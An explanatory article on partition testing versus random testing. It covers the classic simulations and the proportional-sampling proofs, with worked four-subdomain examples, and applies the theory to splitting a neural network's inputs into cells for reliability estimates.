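# Partition testing theory and what it implies for dividing a neural network's inputs into verified cells

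## What is partition testing, and what is it compared with?

In partition testing, a tester divides all of a computer program's possible inputs into classes and runs the program on a few inputs from each class. It is usually compared with random testing, in which the tester draws inputs at random from the whole range without regard to classes. Software engineers have compared the two since the 1980s. The comparison now also matters for neural networks, because some methods of estimating a network's reliability divide its inputs into many small regions and treat each region as a class.

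Both methods exist because testers cannot try every input. A function that adds two 32-bit integers accepts 2^64 pairs of numbers, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Testers therefore have to choose a sample of inputs.

### One input standing for many

If all inputs in a class behave alike, testing one shows how the others behave, so only one test per class is needed. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe how freely testers can choose the classes. A tester can base them on the specification (the statement of what the program should do), the structure of the code, the history of the project or a programmer's private worries. One division might sort inputs by the feature they use, and another by whether they make the program use a data structure that somebody distrusts. Intersecting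 the two gives narrower classes, such as the inputs that use both feature 2 and the distrusted data structure.

Hamlet and Taylor illustrate partition testing with a program that receives three whole numbers, the sides of a triangle, and prints the triangle's type. The specification suggests three classes of input: equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. A tester might try one triple from each class, such as (5, 5, 5), (5, 8, 8) and (3, 4, 5).

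Suppose the program mistakenly prints "equilateral" whenever A equals B, without checking C. All three tests pass, but the program gives the wrong answer for (5, 5, 8). Within the isosceles class, it fails on triples with A = B and succeeds on those with B = C or A = C. By symmetry, the failing triples make up a third of the class, so a tester who picks one isosceles triple at random misses the fault two times in three.

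Hamlet and Taylor call a subdomain (one class of the division) *homogeneous* if the program succeeds on every input in it or fails on every input in it. Splitting the isosceles class by which two sides are equal would make the pieces homogeneous, but before testing nobody knows about the mistake that makes this split useful. Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing divisions after the failures are known to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

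A small theorem supports this. Suppose two inputs share a class only if the specification requires the same output for both and the program produces the same output for both. Inputs in a class are then interchangeable, so one test from every non-empty class settles whether the program is correct. The program is correct exactly when every class whose required and actual outputs differ, such as "should be isosceles, prints equilateral", is empty. Testing that never hits such a class does not show that it is empty, which takes a proof, so testing with perfect classes amounts to proving the program correct. In practice testers settle for roughly homogeneous classes, where one input may not represent the rest, and they may take several inputs from each.

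### The terms, and an identity that connects them

A program's *input domain* is the set of all inputs it can receive. The program fails on an input when the specification does not allow the output it produces. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) formalizes this for deterministic programs that turn one input into one output. Interactive programs also fit if a whole sequence of actions, starting from a reset, is treated as one input.

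A *test oracle* is the person, formula or program that checks whether outputs are correct. In a few cases, the check is easy to automate. For example, a machine can check that software that encodes and then decodes a message returns the original. Hamlet and Taylor note that most programs have no automatic oracle, and that this is most limiting for random testing because its appeal depends on running very large numbers of tests.

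The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. The *failure rate*, θ, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the program fail. Where no other distribution is named, θ refers to the operational profile. The faulty triangle program, which fails when A equals B and C differs, shows why the distribution matters. If A, B and C are independent whole numbers drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, θ is 0.0099. If the same program serves a geometry course in which half of the submitted triples are isosceles, and each pair of sides is equally likely to be the equal one, θ is 1/6.

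Profiles are hard to obtain. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, a survey of the debate, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) point out that a new product has no usage history, that usage can change over a product's life, and that different customers may use the same component in different ways. They add that testers looking for faults may not need a profile, since they may have no wish to favour one fault over another. Many of the classical studies therefore draw inputs uniformly and define the failure rate as the share of failing inputs in the domain. Comparing results requires checking which definition each study used.

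A *partition* divides the input domain into subdomains that do not overlap and together cover the whole domain. Some popular testing methods use subdomains that do overlap. For example, a tester who wants every statement in the code to run at least once groups inputs by the statements they execute. A single input executes many statements, so the groups overlap. Intersecting them yields a true partition, although Hamlet and Taylor warn that the new subdomains may lack the natural meaning of the original groups.

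The *weight* of subdomain i, written w_i, is the probability under the operational profile that an input falls in it. Write θ_i for the failure rate of an input drawn from the profile but restricted to subdomain i. An input lands in exactly one subdomain. It lands in subdomain i with probability w_i, and once there it causes a failure with probability θ_i. Adding over the subdomains gives

θ = Σ w_i θ_i

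The identity holds exactly for any partition. It fails if subdomains overlap, because the sum then counts some failures more than once. Testers usually draw inputs uniformly within each subdomain, which estimates θ_i correctly only if usage there is also uniform or the failure rate doesn't vary with usage. Hamlet and Taylor defend this practice by arguing that a tester who knew usage was uneven within a subdomain would split it further.

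*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sum to language models that read the hazard statements listed for chemical substances. It puts substances with one hazard statement in a subdomain with weight 0.20 and substances with two or more in a subdomain with weight 0.80. The paper sets these weights itself instead of measuring them from a usage log. To measure w_i, an assessor would have to sort live requests into the subdomains from the input alone. This division depends on the official record, which is the right answer, so the assessor would need a stand-in that is visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

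Chen and colleagues separate the choice of partition in any partition-testing strategy from the choice of *allocation*, the rule that fixes how many of the n available tests go to each subdomain. Random testing involves neither choice, since it draws each test independently from the whole input domain, so the number that lands in any subdomain is random.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

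Chen and colleagues trace the debate over partition testing and random testing to two books. Thayer, Lipow and Nelson (1978), in *Software reliability*, recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. A year later, Glen Myers's textbook on testing called it probably the poorest way of designing test cases. The third edition, *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012), still ranks random-input testing as the least effective methodology of all. The disagreement prompted Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, to simulate both methods, and they found a surprisingly small difference.

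The two sides seem to have been answering different questions, at least in part. For Myers, testing meant running a program to find errors. Thayer and his co-authors were writing about reliability, and at the end of a project the pressing question is how often the program will fail for its users. The first kind of testing is now called *debug testing*, which looks for faults so that developers can repair them. Researchers have mostly scored it by its *detection probability*, the chance that a set of tests reveals at least one failure. The second kind is called *assessment testing*, or operational testing by Frankl and colleagues, and it estimates how reliable the program is in use.

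One set of tests is rarely good for both finding bugs and estimating reliability. A tester looking for bugs picks unusual inputs because they are more likely to cause failures, but the results are a poor guide to how the program performs in ordinary use. A sample that matches ordinary use may contain hardly any failures to learn from.

Testing can also find many faults without making a system much more reliable for its users. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, which found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years improves reliability as much as removing a thousand of those. Frankl and colleagues add that operational testing tends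 to reveal the frequent failures first, so repairs go where users will notice them.

Once developers have fixed the faults that a set of debug tests exposed, the same tests will pass. Hamlet and Taylor do not find this reassuring, because the tester chose those inputs to find faults that are now gone.

Debug testing is still needed. Frankl and colleagues measure the importance of a fault only by how often it causes failures, and they acknowledge that this leaves out how bad the failures are. A failure that would kill somebody may be so rare that no practical random sample will contain it. Hamlet and Taylor, who are critical of partition testing, hold that it is the only way to look for such failures, because a tester can build a subdomain around the feared event. Practitioners disagree about debug testing too. According to Frankl and colleagues, the Cleanroom development method relies on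 formal methods and random testing and generally omits debug testing, and the testing author Boris Beizer attacked it for creating false confidence.

Either method can be used to find faults or to estimate reliability. For self-driving cars, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and their co-authors liken driving or simulating enormous distances to random testing, and staging selected dangerous scenarios to partition testing. They point out that staged scenarios can support a reliability estimate if the assessor also accounts for how often each kind of scenario occurs and how usage is distributed within it. This applies the identity above. Random testing also finds faults, and under fairly ordinary conditions it can find them more effectively than partition testing. Researchers have begun to study both aims together, as in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on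 language models for code that considers failure discovery and accuracy estimation.

### Neural networks and their cells

A neural-network classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "red" or "green" for a photograph of a traffic light. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples during training, so its code has no readable branches that a tester could use to build classes. Very small changes to an input can also flip the label, even when a person would see no difference. A network has *local robustness* in a small region of inputs if it gives the same label throughout that region. If the true label is also constant there, the network is either right everywhere in the region or wrong everywhere, which makes the region a homogeneous subdomain in Hamlet and Taylor's sense. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*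 (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which cites Hamlet and Taylor as an inspiration, divides the input space into small *cells*, estimates how often the network mislabels inputs in each, and combines the results with the weighted sum. For a classifier, θ becomes the *probability of misclassification per input*.

### An example with four subdomains

Suppose a system's input domain is divided into four subdomains, and a tester can run at most 100 tests. The tester knows the subdomains' weights but not their failure rates. There are two possibilities to compare.

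| Subdomain | Weight w_i | Failure rate θ_i, case one | Failure rate θ_i, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.0087 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |

In case one the system does worst where users seldom go:

θ = 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0002 + 0.0009 + 0.0050 = 0.0061

In case two every failure lies in the subdomain that users visit most, thinly spread among successes:

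θ = 0.70 × 0.0087 = 0.00609, or 0.0061 after rounding

Users of either system would see about 61 failures in 10,000 inputs. The tester cannot determine from the weights alone which case holds, but must still divide the 100 tests among the subdomains. Even allocation gives each subdomain 25 tests. Allocation by weight gives them 70, 20, 9 and 1, which leaves one test for the subdomain where half the inputs fail in case one.

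## Does partition testing find more failures than random testing?

Sometimes it does, and the gap depends on where the failures lie. In the system with four subdomains, a tester with a budget of 100 tests could run 25 in each subdomain. This is almost certain to find a failure in case one, where tests in subdomain 4 fail half the time, but has only about a 20% chance in case two, where the failures are spread thinly through subdomain 1. Random testing has a 46% chance in both cases.

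### The two detection formulas

A test drawn from the operational profile succeeds with probability 1 − θ. If the tests are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

P_random = 1 − (1 − θ)^n

In partition testing, n_i of the tests go to subdomain i, and each of these succeeds with probability 1 − θ_i. Multiplying across all the tests in all the subdomains gives the chance that nothing fails, so

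P_partition = 1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i)

For a fair comparison the n_i must add up to n.

In the example, 100 random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9939^100 = 0.46. With 25 tests in each subdomain, partition testing almost certainly finds a failure in case one, because the chance that all the tests in subdomain 4 succeed is 0.5^25, or about one in 33 million. In case two, the probability of finding a failure is 1 − 0.9913^25 = 0.20, because only the 25 tests in subdomain 1 can fail.

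The formulas are awkward to compare by eye, but there is a useful shortcut. Chen and colleagues also count the expected number of failures, which is nθ for random testing and Σ n_i θ_i for partition testing, and they note that it comes close to the detection probability when all the failure rates are small. Since θ = Σ w_i θ_i, the partition tester's expected number exceeds the random tester's by

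Σ (n_i − n·w_i) θ_i

Here n·w_i is the average number of tests that random testing puts in subdomain i. Partition testing gains where it gives a failing subdomain more tests than that and loses where it gives fewer. The sum is about +12 in case one and −0.39 in case two. Many of the simulation results follow from this expression.

### Duran and Ntafos's simulated programs

A tester doesn't know the failure rates that the formulas need. Duran and Ntafos got round this in 1984 by simulating programs with 25 or 50 subdomains, whose weights they drew at random from a uniform distribution. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate of at least 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The partition tester ran one test per subdomain, and the random tester ran the same number in total. These settings seem to favour partition testing, since nearly all the inputs in a subdomain either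 pass or fail together.

A survey by Zhu and co-authors (1997) describes a second series, in which failure rates varied evenly between zero and a ceiling that Duran and Ntafos raised from 0.01 to 1. Duran and Ntafos also compared the two methods by the expected number of errors found, counting at most one per subdomain. With one test in each subdomain, partition testing is expected to find Σ θ_i errors. Random testing is expected to find Σ [1 − (1 − w_i θ_i)^n], where w_i θ_i is the probability that a random test lands in subdomain i and fails there.

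Partition testing had a small advantage. Hamlet and Taylor reran the case with 25 subdomains and got detection probabilities of 0.68 for partition testing and 0.58 for random testing. In this case, 32 random tests are as effective on average as 25 partitioned ones, so random testing is more cost-effective if a partitioned test costs more than 1.28 times as much as a random one. Duran and Ntafos also found 100 random tests superior to 50 partitioned ones. They considered the 100 random tests cheaper, and the comparison supported their conclusion that random testing would often be more cost-effective.

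The gap was so small because Duran and Ntafos drew the weights without regard to the failure rates. Over many simulated programs, random testing therefore put an average of one test in each failing subdomain, the same as partition testing. The two methods differed only because the weights were uneven. When a subdomain with a high failure rate has a small weight, random testing will probably miss it. When the subdomain has a large weight, random testing hits it several times, but the extra hits add little because one failure is enough.

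### Varying the simulation

Hamlet and Taylor found the result counterintuitive and looked for conditions that would make partition testing clearly better. They began with the simplest model, in which every subdomain has the same weight and gets one test. In this model, partition testing has its largest advantage when all the failures lie in one subdomain. With K subdomains, that subdomain's failure rate, and so the chance that its one test fails, is Kθ. K random tests detect at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^K.

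Suppose there are 50 subdomains. If the program fails on 1% of inputs, partition testing has a 50% chance of finding a failure and random testing has a 39.5% chance, so the ratio of random to partition is 0.79. If the program fails on 0.1% of inputs, the ratio rises to 0.98 and the choice of method hardly matters. In this model, partition testing has its largest advantage when Kθ = 1, where the program fails on every input in one subdomain and partition testing is certain to find a failure. Random testing then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as K grows. To get this advantage on a program that fails once in 100,000 inputs, a tester would need 100,000 equally likely subdomains, one of which contained all the failures and nothing else.

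Hamlet and Taylor then went back to the random weights and changed the other settings, including the number of subdomains and the number of tests in each. The table gives some of their results for 25 subdomains. A "bad" subdomain is one with a high failure rate.

| What varied | Setting | Partition testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a subdomain is bad | 1% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| | 4% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
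| | 10% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| | 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Homogeneity | bad ones fail on over 80% of inputs, others on under 20% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| | over 90%, under 10% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | over 95%, under 5% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | over 99%, under 1% | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The share of bad subdomains made little difference to the gap. Making only the bad subdomains more homogeneous, from "over 80%" to "over 99%", also had little effect, with partition testing staying between 0.63 and 0.69 and random testing between 0.56 and 0.60. Hamlet and Taylor reported that random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case, and that the results were not very sensitive to homogeneity.

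The last row of the table seems inconsistent with this, since 0.34 is only 69% of 0.49. Hamlet and Taylor give a ratio of 0.85 for it, probably because they calculated the ratio for each simulated program and then averaged the ratios. With a 2% chance of a bad subdomain, about 60% of the simulated programs have none at all (0.98^25 = 0.60). The two methods perform almost alike on those programs, which raises the average ratio. In the homogeneity rows, the average failure rate also falls from about 12% to about 2.5% as the subdomains become more homogeneous, so these rows don't isolate the effect of homogeneity.

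Small differences between rows mean little. Hamlet and Taylor's tables include the original 1984 settings twice, with partition testing at 0.75 in one and 0.68 in the other. Because the failure rates are independent, the detection formula gives an exact average of 0.67.

### Too many failures

Hamlet and Taylor were uneasy about the failure rates in these models. When they reproduced the 1984 case, the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than anyone should expect of released software. Even in the case with the widest gap between the methods, the average failure rate was 1.7%.

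The high rate also favours random testing. The ordinary subdomains, which fail on fewer than 4.9% of inputs, fail on 2.45% on average. Because they make up 98% of the subdomains, they contribute about 0.024 to the overall failure rate, while the bad subdomains contribute about 0.020. A random tester who never hits a bad subdomain therefore still has a one-in-forty chance of a failure on every test. If the ordinary subdomains never failed and the bad ones always did, partition testing would have a clear advantage, detecting a failure with probability 0.40 (1 − 0.98^25), compared with roughly 0.25 for random testing. Zhu and co-authors call the 2% and 98% split "rather arbitrary", and the result does depend on it.

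Chen and colleagues report that Loo and Tsai (1988) independently simulated a wider range of situations and also found that random testing does better under certain conditions, particularly early in testing. Failures are presumably common and widespread then, so a tester can find one without targeting particular inputs. In *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, Ntafos (2001) described this early work, including his own, as indicating no significant advantage for partition testing in detection probability. This measure reflects only whether testing finds at least one failure, not how many it finds or which ones.

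### Failures that users rarely reach

Hamlet and Taylor also doubted that real partitions produce uniformly distributed weights, and they noted that the 1984 model did not link how often users visit a subdomain to how often it fails. Such a link seems likely, since developers and early users tend to notice failures in the features that everybody uses.

They added the link by basing each subdomain's weight partly on 1 − θ_i, so that subdomains with high failure rates were rarely used. Without the link, partition testing scored 0.68 and random testing 0.58. The scores were 0.69 and 0.52 when 1 − θ_i made up half of the weight, 0.71 and 0.48 when it made up nine-tenths, and 0.64 and 0.47 when it made up all of it. Partition testing's score hardly changed because it samples every subdomain regardless of use.

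In this last case, random testing still had a 0.47 probability of finding at least one failure, even though it would almost never reach a bad subdomain. Nearly all of that probability comes from the ordinary subdomains, where 25 tests with a 2.45% chance of failure each give 1 − 0.9755^25 = 0.46.

Hamlet and Taylor's next model did away with these easy failures. It contained *hidden* subdomains, which random tests practically never reach. Their figures fit a program that fails on one input in 100,000 and has 25 subdomains, 20 hidden and 5 exposed, with one partitioned test in each. In 25 tests, random testing has a 0.00025 chance of finding a failure. The chance for partition testing depends on how often the hidden subdomains fail:

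| Failure rate in the hidden subdomains | Partition testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.00025 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00025 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.00025 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |

Partition testing is about 700 times as likely as random testing to find a failure when the hidden subdomains fail on 1% of inputs. When they never fail, it is only a fifth as likely, because 20 of the 25 tests go to subdomains where they cannot find a failure. The two methods are equally likely to find a failure when the hidden subdomains fail at the same rate as the program as a whole. The 0.63 limit of the simplest model therefore holds only for subdomains of equal weight, and at low overall failure rates the gap can be very large in either direction.

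In another experiment, Hamlet and Taylor used 24 hidden subdomains and one exposed subdomain, whose failure rate they adjusted to keep the overall rate constant. Each hidden subdomain had a small chance of being one where every input fails. Partition testing was clearly better when that chance was 1% or more and the overall failure rate was low, but random testing was significantly better when the chance was 0.1%. In that case, only about one simulated program in 42 contains a hidden subdomain where every input fails, and in the others the partition tester spends 24 of 25 tests on subdomains with few failures to find.

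### Why homogeneity matters less than it seems

Duran and Ntafos treated homogeneity as the important property of a partition. Hamlet and Taylor checked this in the model with 24 hidden subdomains by letting the failure rates of the bad subdomains vary from 20% to 100% in one version and from 90% to 100% in another. Partition testing was at most 22% less effective in the first, less homogeneous version, and there was no difference when 0.1% or fewer of the subdomains were bad.

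This makes sense if the tester only needs to see one failure. If 60% of a subdomain's inputs fail, one test has a 60% chance of exposing the problem and two tests have an 84% chance, so making the subdomain more homogeneous adds little. A subdomain in which every input succeeds is perfectly homogeneous, but tests there can never expose a failure. In case two of the four-subdomain example, partition testing does so badly because 75 tests go to subdomains 2, 3 and 4, which are all perfectly homogeneous.

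Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more heavily in regions where failures can occur. A few subdomains with failure rates far above the overall rate are more useful than many nearly homogeneous ones with ordinary failure rates. They took this as a challenge to coverage methods, which aim to test every feature or piece of code at least once, because these methods spread tests evenly and ignore where failures are likely. Dividing inputs by the specification alone, or intersecting the subdomains of several methods, should be among the least effective ways to expose failures, although practitioners trust these methods most. They still considered coverage useful for devising tests and did not want to abandon it.

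The best-supported claim is the one about where tests go, which follows directly from Σ (n_i − n·w_i) θ_i. The claim about homogeneity is weaker. It holds for bad subdomains that are already easy to expose, but a pure subdomain also concentrates the failures. If a tester splits a subdomain that fails on 1% of its inputs and isolates those inputs, any test in the new piece will fail. As with the triangle program, though, the tester would have to know about the failures first.

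### Suspicion testing

If partition testing works by concentrating tests where failures are likely, a tester should build subdomains around whatever seems most likely to be broken. Hamlet and Taylor proposed this under the name *suspicion testing*. They listed routines (self-contained pieces of a program) that deserve distrust:

- a routine written by the least experienced programmer on the project
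- a routine that has failed before, in development or in use
- a routine that failed an inspection and needed substantial changes late in the design
- a routine affected by a design change after most of the coding was complete
- a routine that makes a designer or programmer uneasy

When testing the whole system, the tester makes sure that every routine runs but aims more tests at the suspect ones. The tester also runs more tests on suspect routines when testing routines individually. For example, if N random tests are enough to take every branch of the code, the tester runs 5N on a suspect routine.

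The simulations suggest that a suspect subdomain justifies extra tests only if its failure rate is above the overall rate. Since released programs fail rarely, a rather vague suspicion could be enough. A wrong suspicion, though, takes tests away from other subdomains. Suspect subdomains can also overlap, for example when an inexperienced programmer wrote a routine that later failed an inspection, but Hamlet and Taylor's formulas assume no overlap. They expected overlap to help if the shared inputs fail often, but only until developers fix the faults that cause those failures. They derived suspicion testing from their model and did not try it on a real program.

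### The cost of making the partition

The comparisons so far use the same number of tests for each method and ignore the work of creating the partition. Someone has to read the specification or analyse the code to define the subdomains, then find an input in each.

*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) compares random testing with an idealized systematic technique, the most effective one possible, which takes exactly one input from each subdomain of an error-based partition. Böhme and Paul assume that this technique spends a fixed amount of analysis time on each input, and they ask how long that analysis can take before the technique becomes less efficient than random testing.

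Suppose a program has 1,000 equally likely subdomains and fails on every input in one of them and nowhere else. Testing each subdomain once, in random order, finds the failure after about 500 tests on average. Random testing takes 1,000 on average because it sometimes repeats subdomains. So even in this best case, where the subdomains are perfectly homogeneous, partition testing is more efficient only if each test, including its share of the analysis, takes less than twice the effort of a random test.

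The threshold is higher when checking outputs takes a lot of effort. If a person has to judge every result, the seven extra tests in the comparison of 32 with 25 require seven extra judgements, which may take more effort than the analysis.

### Experiments on real programs

Duran and Ntafos also tried random testing on real programs, which give more direct evidence than invented ones. They concluded that the results confirmed random testing was useful for validating software. It could find faults in these experiments, but its success varied widely with the program and the inputs drawn. The experiments did not measure how much its performance differed from that of partition testing.

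Zhu and co-authors describe several later experiments, few of which compare partition and random testing directly. In 1984 Ntafos compared random testing with two coverage methods on 14 small programs, scoring each by the share of planted faults it caught. He drew both the random and the systematic tests from the same large random pool, modifying tests as needed to satisfy each coverage method.

Basili and Selby (1987) asked 74 testers to look for faults in four programs. The testers used functional testing (tests built from the specification), structural testing (tests that run every statement) or code reading. Professional programmers found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. Functional testing found more faults than structural testing but did not find them faster. The number of faults found also depended on the type of program, and different techniques were good at different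 types of fault. The study did not include random testing, but because its results varied with program and fault type, they are a reason to distrust any single figure for how much partitioning helps.

Frankl and Weiss (1993) measured detection probability more directly. They generated many test sets for nine small programs and recorded what share of the sets exposed an error. They compared branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch in the code, with the stricter "all-uses" criterion, which requires them to follow each value from where the program sets it to where it uses it. All-uses was more effective on five of the nine programs, and on four when the test sets were of similar size. For all-uses, detection clearly improved with coverage only above about 97%.

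Zhu and co-authors also report Dick Hamlet's objection that experiments of this kind typically use "a small set of toy programs" and tests that people have written without controls. They add that the known faults may be easier or harder to find than the usual ones. They doubt that such experiments can distinguish methods whose differences are subtle, and the 1984 simulations suggest that the differences here are subtle.

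Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, systematically compared partition testing with random testing and concluded that some earlier claims about partition testing's inefficiency were incorrect. They created partitions using experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing informative combinations of conditions, and illustrated the method on a real application. Their conclusion conflicts less with the simulations than it may seem, since Hamlet and Taylor's own models include cases in which partition testing outperforms random testing by a factor of hundreds. The theorems of the 1990s give conditions under which partition testing does at least as well as random testing, even when the tester doesn't know where the failures are.

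In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So fed streams of random characters to the standard UNIX programs and crashed between 25% and 33% of them on every version of UNIX they tested. They needed no specification to recognise a crash as a failure, so each test took very little effort. They ran no partitioned tests for comparison. Streams of random characters also look nothing like ordinary use, so the crash rate does not measure how often these programs failed for their users.

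## When is partition testing guaranteed to do no worse?

Partition testing never does worse than random testing when each subdomain's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs. A tester can follow this rule, called *proportional sampling*, without knowing where the failures are, and no other rule gives the same assurance for every program. But the tester gives up most of the large gains that partition testing can make when extra tests happen to go to the subdomains where failures are concentrated.

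### The best case and the worst case

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, were the first to study the question with algebra instead of simulation. In their model, the domain has d inputs, of which m fail, and subdomain i has d_i inputs, of which m_i fail. The tester draws inputs uniformly, so subdomain i has weight w_i = d_i/d and failure rate θ_i = m_i/d_i.

Partition testing does best when the partition gathers the failing inputs together. If one subdomain contains only failing inputs, a single test there detects a failure with probability 1. More generally, if every subdomain gets at least one test, the detection probability is at least the highest failure rate of any subdomain.

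Partition testing does worst when all the failing inputs lie in the subdomain with the lowest *sampling rate*, which is the number of tests per input, n_i/d_i. Subdomain i contributes n_i θ_i = (n_i/d_i) × m_i to the expected number of failures, so each failing input adds its subdomain's sampling rate to that number.

Partition testing can do much worse than random testing. Suppose that 10 of a program's 10,000 inputs fail, and a tester creates 100 subdomains and runs one test in each. Ninety-nine subdomains each contain a single input that the program handles correctly, and the last contains the other 9,901 inputs, including all 10 failures. Partition testing finds a failure with probability 10/9,901, or about 0.001. A hundred random tests find one with probability of about 0.095, about 94 times as high.

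Weyuker and Jeng derived several conditions under which partition testing beats random testing. Most of them involve the subdomains' failure rates, which testers rarely know in advance. One condition involves only what the tester controls. If all subdomains have the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. The two are equally likely if the failing inputs are also equally divided among the subdomains.

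### Proportional sampling and its proof

Few natural partitions have subdomains of equal size. Chen and Yu (1994) removed that requirement by showing that the sampling rates are what must be equal. If one subdomain is twice as large as another, it should get twice as many tests. In terms of weights, the rule is

n_i = n·w_i

The proof takes a few lines and relies on the logarithm being concave. This means its graph bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

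Start with the probability that partition testing finds nothing, Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i). Taking logarithms and substituting n·w_i for n_i gives

log(1 − P_partition) = n Σ w_i log(1 − θ_i)

The weights add up to 1, so the sum on the right is a weighted average of logarithms. By concavity,

n Σ w_i log(1 − θ_i) ≤ n log(Σ w_i (1 − θ_i)) = n log(1 − θ) = log(1 − P_random)

Partition testing is therefore at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, so P_partition ≥ P_random. If some θ_i equals 1, log(1 − θ_i) is undefined, but partition testing is then certain to find a failure. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the two probabilities are equal only when every subdomain has the same failure rate.

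### From sizes to operational weights

Chen and Yu measured subdomains by size, but their proof needs only three facts: the weights add up to 1, θ equals Σ w_i θ_i, and each test in subdomain i fails independently with probability θ_i. All three hold when w_i is the probability that a user's input falls in subdomain i and the tester draws inputs within each subdomain from the operational profile. Allocating tests in proportion to these weights is then at least as likely to find a failure as running the same number of random tests from the profile.

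The guarantee depends on drawing tests within each subdomain according to the profile. Suppose a subdomain contains 1,000 inputs, of which 10 fail, and those 10 account for half of the subdomain's use. A test drawn from the profile within this subdomain fails with probability 0.5, but a test drawn uniformly fails with probability 0.01. A tester who weights the subdomains by use and then draws uniformly inside them therefore has no guarantee against random testing from the profile. The remedy is to split such a subdomain further, as Hamlet and Taylor advise, and let the sampling rates reflect the profile.

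The proof also allows the tester to draw the same input twice. Repeats waste tests, but they are rare when the domain is large. In *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000) worked out how many draws a tester needs, on average, to get a given number of distinct inputs when repeats are allowed, and proved that the distinct inputs are at least as good as that larger number of draws. According to Chen and colleagues, the two detection probabilities were within 0.1% of each other in simulations once the domain had 153 or more inputs.

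### Why no other rule works for every program

Suppose a tester allocates tests disproportionately. The actual numbers n_i and the proportional numbers n·w_i both add up to n, so at least one subdomain gets fewer tests than its proportional number. If a program fails only in that subdomain, and only on a small share of the inputs there, partition testing finds a failure with probability close to n_i θ_i, while random testing finds one with probability close to n·w_i θ_i, which is larger. So for any disproportionate allocation, random testing does better on some program.

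Chen and colleagues call a strategy *safe* for a program if it does at least as well as random testing wherever that program's failing inputs are, and *universally safe* if this is true of every program. Proportional sampling is the only universally safe strategy. A strategy that is safe for one particular program can differ from proportional sampling, but only by rounding the number of tests in each subdomain if the domain has more than (k − 1)[m(n − 1) − 1] inputs. Here k is the number of subdomains, n is the number of tests and m is the number of failing inputs. For 4 subdomains, 100 tests and 10 failing inputs, the threshold is 2,967 inputs, and most real programs have far more.

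These results assume that the tester knows nothing about the failures. A tester who does know something can depart from proportional sampling and still do at least as well as random testing. The same proof shows when, because n_i/n can take the place of w_i in the averaging step. Partition testing has at least as high a detection probability whenever its expected number of failures is at least nθ, or in symbols

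Σ n_i θ_i ≥ nθ

Partition testing is guaranteed to do no worse than random testing if the tester samples every subdomain with an above-average failure rate at an above-average rate, and every one with a below-average failure rate at a below-average rate. Chen and Yu proved this in 1996, and Leung and colleagues later called such rules "follow-the-crowd" strategies. The tester does not need to know the failure rates, only to have some idea of which subdomains have higher ones. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, suggest judging this from the complexity of the function behind each subdomain or from records of past failures.

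If testers took this advice to its limit, they would put every test in the subdomain with the highest failure rate. Chan and colleagues explain that testers never do this because a program usually has more than one fault, and tests in one subdomain cannot reveal faults whose failures all lie elsewhere. Testers also have other aims, such as trying every function at least once.

Boland, Singh and Cukic (2003), in *Comparing partition and random testing via majorization and Schur functions*, derived general conditions under which partition testing does no worse than random testing. They used majorization, a way of comparing how unevenly two lists of numbers spread the same total. In random testing, each of the n tests has the same probability of failing, θ. In proportional sampling, the probabilities can differ between tests, but they add up to the same total, nθ. For a given total, the probability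 that every test succeeds is highest when the probabilities are all equal, so proportional sampling is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

### The four-subdomain example

In the example with four subdomains, 100 proportional tests go 70, 20, 9 and 1. In case one, the probability of finding at least one failure is

1 − 1^70 × 0.999^20 × 0.99^9 × 0.5^1 = 1 − 0.448 = 0.55

In case two, only the 70 tests in subdomain 1 can fail, and the probability is 1 − 0.9913^70 = 0.46.

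| Allocation of 100 tests | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Proportional (70, 20, 9, 1) | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Even (25 in each subdomain) | almost 1 | 0.20 |

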